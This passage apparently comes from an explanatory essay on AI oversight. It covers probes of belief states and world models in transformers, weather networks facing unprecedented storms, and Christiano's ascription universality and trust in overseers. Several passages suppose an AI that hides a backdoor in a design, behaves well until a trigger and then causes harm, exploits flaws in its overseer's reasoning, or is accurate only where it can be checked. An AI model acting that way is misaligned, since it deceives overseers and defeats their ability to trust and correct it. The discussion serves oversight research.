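| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The observer makes the same prediction about the next digit after 1, 0 as after 0, 1, but believes different things about the machine in each case. If the next digit is a 0, the sequence 1, 0, 0 must continue with a 1, whereas 0, 1, 0 must continue with a 0. A predictor that treated the two histories as equivalent because they led to the same immediate prediction would go wrong one step later.

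A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a summary forward, provably has to represent such histories differently to predict as well as possible. The same requirement is less obvious for a transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols, so Shai and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on two more complicated machines.

One machine has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. If the first letter is an A, the observer's probability for one state rises from a third to 85 per cent, and the other two fall to 7.5 per cent each. Each such set of three probabilities is a belief state, and all the belief states an observer could reach form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The transformer had 64 internal numbers, or activations, at each position in its final layer. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the weighted sums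 of these numbers that best matched the ideal observer's three probabilities. The results reproduced the fractal closely. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and applied it to the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong sequence.

The other machine prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. If the network had tracked only that prediction, it would have represented those belief states alike. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern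 appeared only when they combined all the layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks also contain this kind of pattern.

These were tiny networks, trained only on the machine in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six ordinary language models with 40 machines, including 30 they had designed. They showed the models 20,000 letters from a machine without explanation. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, linear probes recovered the ideal observer's probabilities from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the machine.

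Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models used this information, which was one of the four conditions for belief in the last section. At the last ten positions, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded one belief state with the code for another. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief state, which did not happen when the inserted code was for an unrelated belief state. But the belief state includes the information needed to predict the next letter, and replacing that information alone might have changed the predictions. Balcells and colleagues could also alter the rest of the belief state and detect the alteration in later layers, but it remains unclear whether the rest affects predictions further ahead.

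The models also seemed to contain information that they didn't use in their predictions. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a rule based only on the last three to five letters. Yet for most combinations of model and machine, Balcells and colleagues could extract better predictions from the model's activations than the model gave as output. They used programs trained on the correct probabilities to do this, so some of the improvement may come from those programs. If none of it does, this is a small example of Christiano's worry that a network may work out more internally than it includes in its answers.

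For most types of machine, probes also did fairly well on activations from sequences that lacked the machine's longer patterns, so part of a high R² comes from something other than those patterns. The machines tested had little randomness and distinctive belief states, and the results may not extend to others. The main limitation for an overseer is that looking for an ideal observer's probabilities requires working them out first, which requires knowing the machine, and nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. Shai and colleagues add that for ordinary language, or even a realistic board game, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it in some unknown way.

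### Orbits without Newton

The ideal observer in these experiments has a world model, an internal account of the states and laws behind the data. A network might instead rely on rules of thumb that only fit the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares this difference to the one between Kepler and Newton. Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's laws explained those shapes and also applied to problems unrelated to planets.

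Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, only to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, so the network might have learned to track these.

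To find out, they fine-tuned it, which means training an already trained network a little further on a new task. The new task was to give the gravitational force on a planet. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and the network's answers for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to see what law its answers followed. Newton's law is:

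F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. From one sample of solar systems, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance plays no part. From another it returned F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same search to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it returned Newton's law all five times.

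That comparison slightly favors the simple predictor, which was given the planet's mass. The network could not have worked the mass out from the orbit, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses do not change along an orbit, so the network then had only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions depend on both masses. The search still returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r) rather than Newton's law.

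A network might have learned Newton's laws in a form that does not make force easy to calculate, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner has to favour some rules over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. A network with a world model should favour rules that depend on the state of the world. In the board game Othello, for instance, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that models the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns something new.

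For Othello, the probe works as follows. The researchers give every board position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves with the labels of the positions they lead to, and record what it predicts for other sequences. Then they start again with new labels, 100 times in all. There is no right answer for a position whose label the network has not seen, so they look only at which sequences receive the same prediction:

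R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB is high if the network respects states, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes them. A network that always predicted 1 would respect states perfectly and distinguish none. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Five types of network learned to predict moves from 20 million Othello games, and at least 99 per cent of the moves that each network ranked most likely were legal. On the probe, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting states (treating identical boards alike) and 0.62 for distinguishing them (telling different boards apart). A transformer of the same design with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved the first score and had lowered the second. In a much simpler task, following a counter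 along a row of five squares, a transformer that never made an illegal move scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa and colleagues suggested that the Othello networks, which were trained to predict moves, might treat two different boards as the same if both allow exactly the same next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the two boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. When the researchers trained one network to reproduce the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

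This result can be reconciled with that of Shai and colleagues, whose networks kept histories apart even when the next prediction was the same, because the experiments measure different things. A linear probe shows what information the activations contain, while the inductive bias probe measures which similarities a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network could contain a full description of the board and still rely mostly on the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues' own results provide some evidence of this. When they trained transformers to tell which player had more pieces on the board, the one previously trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one without that training. That gain would be hard to explain if the first network had learned nothing about the board beyond the legal moves.

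Vafa and colleagues found something similar in a small experiment with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models a planet's path and the strength of the force at ten points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and had them fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, and none followed Newton's law. The models had all been trained on a great deal of text about gravity and could have stated the law if asked, but they failed to apply it to a table of unlabelled numbers. A physics student might fail in the same way. Failing such a test therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a belief, but it does show that an overseer can't assume the network will use that belief wherever it applies.

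### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of a few choices in its design. One was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every interval as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly learned this. The best linear reading of a coordinate from its symbol had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The law of gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately without a good map of space.

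One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than symbols. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to errors that build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added small random errors to the positions during training so the network learned to correct them. With this change, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than symbols at every amount of training data they tried.

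The resulting network was accurate, but it still did not work mainly by computing forces. That depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could see. Newton's laws need only two positions to predict the next one. The change from the previous position to the current one gives the velocity, and gravity at the current position gives the acceleration:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

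Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is 1/r², and the time step is 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), it would reach (1.020, 0.199) at constant velocity. Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A predictor given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, without any concept of force.

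Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity.

| Context length | Best R² for the force | Best R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with a short context represents force almost perfectly, and the one with a long context does the same for the ellipse. The long-context network also predicts better over long periods, because an estimate based on many positions is less sensitive to errors in any of them. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore choose the one that had not found Newton's law. Planets in these simulations do move in ellipses, so that network isn't mistaken. But if a second large planet disturbed the orbit, an ellipse would no longer predict it well, whereas a network that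 calculated forces might be able to take the second planet into account. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but describe this as speculation.

Liu and colleagues' simulations were also easier than the original ones, because the sun's pull had the same strength in every system and two positions were enough to predict the next. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass, which two positions would not have revealed. The evidence for the two kinds of network comes from probes, which show that force or shape is easy to read from the activations. In these simulations, force depends only on the planet's position, which may be why a probe can partly recover it even from a network that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues did not alter a network's representation of force to see whether the planet's predicted path changed. They also knew which law to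 look for, whereas an overseer who had never heard of Newton would not have thought to probe for force.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is a practical test of whether networks learn physical laws, because the laws are known and forecasters already use the networks. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether FourCastNet, a neural network trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979, could forecast a storm stronger than any it had seen. If it had learned how storms intensify, it might be able to predict how a violent storm behaves from examples of weaker ones.

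Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on a scale that goes up to 5. For comparison, they trained other networks on all the data, and others with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

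The networks whose training data included strong storms forecast such storms reasonably well, though they tended to underestimate their strength, while the networks trained without them failed. For Hurricane Lee, which strengthened very rapidly in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the first group fell below 970 hectopascals, the mark of a Category 5 storm in these data. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly strengthen again, and their forecasts never fell below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data.

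These networks predicted ordinary weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms about as well as the others did. An overseer who checked only those results would have found nothing wrong.

But the networks had learned something more general than a list of past storms. When Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the networks did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean than networks trained without any strong tropical storms. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. They must have applied what they had learned in one ocean to the other. All the training sets also included strong storms from outside the tropics, with pressures just as low, but these did not help. Such storms draw their energy mainly from contrasts in temperature,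 while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so less of what the networks learned from one kind applied to the other.

Sun and colleagues also tested directly whether the forecasts obeyed a law of physics. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the inward force due to pressure in a tropical cyclone roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

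g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre and V is the wind speed around it. V²/r is the centrifugal force and fV is the effect of the Earth's rotation. The reconstructed weather satisfies this equation, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the network had seen strong storms. So a network can forecast a Category 5 storm fairly well while violating a basic relation between the storm's wind and pressure. This makes it doubtful that the networks were calculating the storm's development from the balance of forces.

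Newer systems do better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. Each system produces a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. The best, FGN, predicted storm tracks better than the leading European physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms scored from 2025. The strongest winds it forecast were still too weak, but its winds and pressures varied together much as they do in the reference data, once the researchers allowed for the errors in each. FGN's training scores each quantity at each place separately and does not directly reward getting the combination right, so something in the network must connect wind with pressure. But its training data included strong storms, so these results cannot show whether the connection would hold for storms outside the range it trained on.

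Google DeepMind has used the same approach in WeatherNext Cyclones, and has published its forecasts in real time since June 2025. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were wrong by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the European system. The network also forecast wind strength better than a specialised American model. Earlier networks had learned from maps of past weather that were too coarse to show a storm's strongest winds, and they reproduced this error. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from records of nearly 5,000 observed storms, including their measured strength. The earlier networks therefore seemed not to understand violent storms at least partly because they had accurately learned misleading data.

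A network's good forecasts of the storms of 2023 to 2025 are only weak evidence that it would correctly forecast a storm more violent than any on record, which a warming climate may produce. Sun and colleagues could detect FourCastNet's failure because they controlled its training data and had real Category 5 storms to compare with its forecasts. A forecast of an unprecedented storm can't be checked this way until the storm arrives, and nothing in the output of the networks trained without strong storms indicated that their forecasts were wrong.

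## When does an overseer know everything the network knows?

Even an overseer who knows everything a network knows, and much more, cannot be closer to the truth than the network on every question. An overseer who was would almost certainly know everything the network knows, but this test is too strict for any overseer to pass.

An overseer who knows everything the network knows, and more, can still be less accurate on some questions. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and it lands on 2. The network knows only that someone rolled the die, while the overseer has also learned that the result is even. The overseer's probability for a 2 rises from one sixth to one third, which makes it more accurate, but their probability for a 6 rises just as much, which makes it less accurate. The overseer also does worse on whether the result is 3 or lower. It is, but they assign this a probability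 of only one third, while the network assigns it one half. Whenever a true fact rules out some possibilities and leaves two or more, the probability of the excluded ones passes to those that remain, and all but one of those are false. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano therefore calls greater accuracy on every quantity an unachievable demand.

The extra fact does reduce the error on average. Over many rolls, the network's answers to "is it a 6?" have an average squared error (the penalty in the Brier score) of 0.139, compared with 0.111 for an overseer who always learns whether the result is odd or even. But these averages depend on how likely each outcome is. Everyone agrees on the probabilities for a fair die, but the probability that a computer design has a backdoor has to come from someone's beliefs, and Christiano uses those of an outside judge.

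### The judge's test

Call the overseer's beliefs E₁, the network's E₂ and the judge's E. On Christiano's definition, E₁ dominates E₂ from the judge's standpoint if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple property Φ.

Each set of beliefs contains a best estimate of every quantity. X is the quantity in question, and "bounded" means that it has a limited range. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 or 0 and the best estimate is a probability. Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about what the overseer and the network believe, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the judge's estimate of X once she has this information, and the right side is what she then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, she trusts the overseer completely, whatever she learns about either party's beliefs.

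Suppose X is whether it will rain tomorrow. The overseer's forecast is 80 per cent and the network's is 30. If the judge learns both forecasts, the right side is 80 per cent, so she must answer 80, even if her own estimate was 50 before. If she learns only the network's forecast, she has to guess the overseer's. If she then considers 80 and 20 equally likely, the right side is 50 per cent, and that must be her answer. The network's forecast can influence her answer only as evidence about the overseer's forecast.

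The test is hard to pass because the judge may hear about both the overseer and the network at once. The table covers 100 hypothetical days on which the overseer gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. It shows how many of those days the judge expects to be rainy, first if the overseer dominates the network and then in a case where the overseer does not.

| Network's forecast | Days | Rainy days if the overseer dominates | Rainy days if not |
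|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 85% | 80 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

In both cases it rains on 80 of the 100 days, so anyone who checked only the overseer's forecasts would find them perfectly reliable. But in the last column, a judge who also hears the network's forecast should say 60 per cent on some days and 85 on others, because the network's forecast contains information about the rain that the overseer has missed.

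Christiano restricts Φ to simple properties because some quantities depend on the overseer's own beliefs. Let X be 1 if the overseer's probability that X is 1 is below 50 per cent, and 0 otherwise. A judge who learns that the overseer's probability is below 50 per cent knows that X is 1, yet the equation requires her own probability to be below 50 per cent. Christiano therefore allows only properties that can be established from a finite number of estimates, each known to limited precision, such as "between 79 and 81 per cent" but not "exactly 80 per cent". He calls this the minimum plausible condition. It can't be sufficient, because it still allows "below 50 per cent", the property that causes the problem in this example.

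Christiano's equation would probably need two more changes before it could cover questions about the overseer. Both appear in a theorem from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), about a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. Roughly, if the method's future probability for a statement is above some threshold, its present estimate should be at least that high. The theorem avoids the paradox by blurring the threshold, so that a probability just above it counts only partly as above, and by requiring only approximate agreement.

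### An overseer for every computation

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some larger computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C. A[C] epistemically dominates C if the beliefs stated in its answers dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable ascription finds in C. A reasonable ascription leaves the difficult computation to C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

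The name recalls the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any other computer's program with only a modest slowdown. Christiano similarly wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. For HCH, an imagined arrangement of people consulting copies of themselves, he hopes that a version with a budget of kn could dominate one with a budget of n, for some fixed k above 1. If k had to grow with n, overseeing larger networks would take disproportionately more computation.

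In the idealised form of the definition, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. Christiano's example is a debate with n rounds, which might dominate any fast computation containing n − 1 alternating moves by opposing sides. The same debate would work for every computation of that complexity, and the debaters would never look at C. This could work only because idealised debaters always find the best argument, however well hidden. For example, they would find a backdoor in a computer design without examining the system that proposed it.

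Real debaters can't search so thoroughly, so in the practical form the overseer may also inspect C and use it as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share the network's parameters and internal activity throughout training. Christiano doesn't expect a practical overseer to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. This lets him split the problem into whether an arrangement would work if everyone in it searched perfectly, and whether access to the network can make up for imperfect search. He has concentrated on the first part, but anyone overseeing an existing network also has to solve the second.

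### What dominance would buy

Dominance would solve the informed oversight problem, where an agent may know things about its actions that the overseer rewarding it does not. Let U(a) be the true value of action a to the people concerned, and let the overseer's reward be their best estimate of it, E₁[U(a)]. Assume also that training has succeeded, so that the agent always takes the action with the highest reward. The argument then takes three steps:

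1. The agent chooses a₁ over a₂, so E₁[U(a₁)] is at least as high as E₁[U(a₂)].
2. The overseer dominates the agent, so the judge adopts the overseer's estimates of both values, even after hearing what the agent believes.
3. The judge therefore also expects a₁ to be at least as good as a₂.

Arbital's requirement was that the reward be an "efficient estimate" of an action's value relative to the agent, and dominance is one way to make this phrase precise.

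Suppose that an agent can propose either a plain computer design worth 60 points or a clever one worth 100. The clever design would do 900 points of damage if it had a backdoor. An overseer who puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 per cent values the clever design at 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 900 = 90, so the agent proposes it. Now suppose that the agent puts the chance at 95 per cent, for reasons the overseer would accept. If she heard them, she would value the design at −850. This overseer does not dominate the agent, and she has rewarded the wrong choice. A dominating overseer would also have put the chance at about 95 per cent, so the agent would have earned more by proposing the plain design.

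The argument applies to an agent only while it keeps doing what the overseer would reward. A network might have learned to behave well until somebody factors a particular enormous number, and then do something harmful. The overseer would know everything the network knew during training, but that might not include how the network would later behave. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, which would require the overseer to search for situations where the network would behave unacceptably.

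The reward must also be an honest estimate of what the judge values. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) considered when a person should hand decisions to an AI system whose values may differ from their own. They proved that handing over every possible decision is rational only if the person would come to agree with the system's preferences after learning its beliefs and values. Handing over a particular kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement, if the system is accurate enough.

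### Letting the overseer decide

The reward argument requires the judge and the overseer to agree only about which action is better, but Christiano's equation also requires them to agree on the figures. Philosophers who study deference to experts call a similar requirement Reflection, under which anyone who learns an expert's opinions should adopt them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues argue in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that Reflection is too demanding when experts may be unsure what their own opinions are.

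In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the world is in state *a* or state *b*, and a judge thinks the two equally likely. An AI system gives *a* a probability of 80 per cent when the state is *a*, and gives *b* 90 per cent when it is *b*. A bet on the right state wins one point and a bet on the wrong state loses one. The judge expects to score zero if she chooses the bet herself, but is certain to win if she lets the system choose. If she learns that the system gives *a* 80 per cent, she will give *a* 100 per cent, because the system gives that answer only in state *a*. The two probabilities differ, so the equation fails, even though she would let the system make every decision.

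Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert should mean preferring to let the expert make any decision on one's behalf. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | E₁[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

That is, if the judge learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate must then be at least t too. In the example, her estimate rises from 50 to 100 per cent when she learns that the system gives *a* at least 80 per cent, which is allowed. The post *Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident about rain. If you heard her say 75 per cent, you would say 70. But if you must choose, before hearing her forecast, which of you will decide on a bet about rain, you may still do better to choose her.

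The condition has to cover amounts as well as yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues describe a case where the judge trusts the expert about every yes-or-no question, and the world has three possible states. A bet pays 29 points in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The judge gives these states probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent, so she expects to lose 0.26 points by taking the bet. But the expert would recommend taking it under every opinion that the expert might hold. An overseer who had earned trust only on yes-or-no questions could therefore make decisions that the judge would expect to be bad.

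Dorst and colleagues show that total trust in an expert is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure, provided that the measures also score estimates of amounts. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) is an attempt to find a version of this result for measures that give a single score to a whole set of estimates. The judge can expect the overseer to be more accurate while accepting that some of the overseer's answers will turn out worse, as in the die example.

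Total trust would be a better requirement than Christiano's equation for an overseer who is unsure of their own opinions, but it doesn't take the network's beliefs into account. In the last column of the rain table, the overseer always says 80 per cent and it rains on 80 per cent of the days, so a judge who hears only the overseer has no reason to disagree. The overseer would always take a bet that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. But a judge who also knows that the network's estimate is 30 per cent puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and would refuse the bet. To rule this out, the judge would have to prefer the overseer's decisions even after learning what the network believes. This requirement is stronger than total trust, which Herrmann and colleagues think is already rare in practice.

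### Whose standpoint?

An overseer may dominate a network from one person's standpoint but not from another's. Christiano says that a debate he judges could be universal from his standpoint, but a debate judged by somebody else could be only if he believed that person knew everything he knew. Google's engineers might therefore conclude that a system serves its users well while the users, who have different beliefs, disagree. Christiano considers this normal for any product, and adds that the engineers could choose to defer to the users where they differ.

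One consequence is that the overseer must know every fact the judge knows. A reader objected that the equation fails if X is a random number the judge has just thought of, even if the network knows nothing that the overseer doesn't. The reader proposed a weaker condition, under which the judge may use her own knowledge. Once she has heard the overseer's estimate of X, further information about the two sets of beliefs must not change her mind:

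E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Christiano replied that this doesn't remove the requirement. Suppose there are two sealed crates, one with 20 coins and the other with 80. The overseer and the network both know which is which, but the judge does not. The judge has privately chosen one crate, and X is the number of coins in it. In Christiano's notation X = Z[Y], where Y is the judge's choice and Z[0] and Z[1] are the contents of the crates. The overseer doesn't know her choice and estimates X at 50. The judge can't learn from this estimate which crate is fuller, so she also estimates 50. If she then learns that the network believes her crate holds 80 coins, she will change her estimate to 80. The new condition fails, although the network knows nothing about the crates that the overseer does not.

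*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI system's output as one reason to weigh with their other reasons, not as a replacement for their own judgment. Christiano's judge does replace her judgment with the overseer's. But an overseer who dominates has already taken account of everything the judge knows, so she has no other reasons to weigh. If she still knows a relevant fact that the overseer lacks, she should use it, and by Christiano's definition the overseer does not dominate.

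The requirement conflicts with some safety measures. Christiano expects people to behave badly when given arbitrary complicated inputs, so he would like the people in HCH to see only small, safe ones. But people can use some of their knowledge only on large inputs, so the restricted HCH would know less than we do and could not be universal from our standpoint. It might still be universal from the standpoint of somebody who knew less. When a reader asked why anyone should rely on such a person's verdict, Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy with an AI system if you could show that, knowing little chemistry, you would expect it to do good. He granted that the system might still cause a chemical disaster that you could have foreseen with your actual knowledge. His answer is reasonable if the missing knowledge has little to do with the possible dangers, but judging whether it does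 requires that same knowledge.

### A convincing overseer who is wrong

Both sides of Christiano's equation are the judge's expectations, and neither refers to what is actually true, so an overseer who is often wrong but always convincing could pass. The test offers some protection, because the judge must keep trusting the overseer whatever she learns about what the overseer and the network believe. If the overseer had won her trust by concealing the network's doubts about a design, she would change her mind on hearing of them, and the overseer would fail. But the test doesn't protect her from a mistake that she, the overseer and the network all share. If a judge and an overseer had both made Ramanujan's mistaken assumption about the zeta function, they would have had no reason to object to his claims about primes.

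Christiano accepts that trust is weaker than knowledge but thinks it is enough for his purpose. People worry about advanced AI because they have reasons to expect harm. If they trust an overseer in the way the definition requires, they no longer expect a network to succeed in tricking that overseer, and those reasons no longer justify the worry. Harm may still occur, and he says researchers should keep looking for other ways it could happen.

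A reader asked whether a trick with a 50 per cent chance of success would count as one that isn't expected to succeed. Christiano replied that the definition sets no such figure, and requires instead that the network have no expected advantage over the overseer in finding an attack. If the network is attempting a trick and the overseer can't tell, the attempt gives the judge no evidence that anything bad will happen. The network might try to exploit a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as excessive optimism about certain plans. A dominating overseer would know about the flaw, and would in some sense endorse it by continuing to reason the same way. The network could still succeed by luck, for instance if it makes an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be right.

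This reply works if the judge has good reasons for her trust, but the definition doesn't require her to have any. Christiano considers the dependence on a judge a defect of his approach. A better definition would probably say directly when a belief is justified. He sees no obvious way to write one, since philosophers have long worked on that problem without making the kind of progress he needs. He chose the awkward name "ascription universality" partly to mark the definition as preliminary and to leave better names free for later ones.

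### Hubinger's version

Evan Hubinger, who raised the lookup-table problem, describes ascription universality differently from Christiano, who compares one system with another. He says a system has it if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it, "relative to our current epistemic state". This is a definition of honesty or transparency, since it compares a system's explicit beliefs with what anyone could find in it by other means.

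The post *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* uses a streetlight that turns itself on in the dark to show how much the two definitions differ. We can say that the streetlight believes it is dark when it is on and light when it is off. No other way of ascribing beliefs to it would tell us more, so it satisfies Hubinger's definition, but it would be useless as an overseer. The post suggests that Hubinger's definition may describe the system under oversight rather than the overseer. If a network satisfied it, an overseer could learn everything the network knew by asking.

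Applying Hubinger's idea of comparing information to the overseer and the network would also help with the crates. The overseer can tell the judge what is in each crate, and the judge, who privately knows which crate she chose, can pick out the right number. The network's beliefs then add nothing, and the overseer doesn't need to know the judge's choice. But the comparison still depends on what we currently believe, so it still needs a judge.

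Christiano thought Hubinger's version was probably the better approach in the long run, although it was a little harder to use in his own arguments. He expected the right definition to work both for informed oversight and for keeping HCH itself secure.

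## How much trust does a record of accurate predictions earn?

An overseer who can't tell whether a network has learned things they don't know can still count how often its predictions have been right. With a standard result in learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from examples, they can use that count to get a guarantee about future errors without understanding how the network works.

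### What an unbroken record proves

Suppose that somebody searches through programs K bits long and finds one that makes no errors on n past cases. If the cases are independent samples from a single source, then with confidence 1 − δ the program's error rate on further cases from that source is at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

To see why, take a program whose true error rate is above some value ε. Its chance of getting all n cases right is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are 2^K programs of K bits, so the chance that any program with an error rate above ε has a perfect record is at most 2^K × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

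For a program of 1,000 bits, 10,000 cases and 99 per cent confidence (δ = 0.01), the bound on the error rate is about 7 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the search over possible programs, because K ln 2 is 693 and ln(1/δ) is only 4.6. If the overseer tests the finished program on 10,000 fresh cases, there is only one program to consider and the K term disappears. A perfect score then puts the error rate below about 1 in 2,200. Fresh cases matter even more for neural networks. A network with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each has a K of 1.6 billion, and would need about 16 billion independent training cases for a bound of 7 per cent. In practice, such networks often do far better on new cases than this bound guarantees.

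The bound doesn't cover new kinds of case, such as the violent storms that were missing from some weather networks' training data. It also allows rare failures. A system with an error rate of 1 in 2,200 that handles a million cases a day makes more than 450 errors a day. To show with 99 per cent confidence that failures happen less than once in a million cases, an overseer needs 4.6 million cases without a failure, or a way to estimate the rate from the network's structure instead of from samples. Every error also counts equally towards the bound, whether the program mislabels a dog or misses a backdoor.

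Finally, the bound applies only to answers of the kind that were checked. It doesn't limit errors in claims that nobody can check, or the program's omission of information it has, such as the existence of a backdoor in a computer it designed.

### Right in general, or only where someone can check

Christiano discussed this gap between checked and unchecked claims with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had asked whether overseeing a network amounts to reverse engineering it. A perfect record fits the hypotheses "it outputs true statements" and "it outputs true statements just where I can check" equally well. If the first had a higher prior probability, Christiano would let the overseer rely on a good record to trust claims that nobody can check, as in the case of Ramanujan.

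Suppose that a predictor makes yes-or-no claims. The overseer initially assigns a probability of 99 per cent that it is guessing, 0.9 per cent that it is right in general, and 0.1 per cent that it is right only where someone can check. The table shows how these probabilities change with each consecutive checked answer that the predictor gets right.

| Correct answers checked | Right in general | Right only where checkable | Guessing |
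|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.0% | 10.0% | practically 0 |

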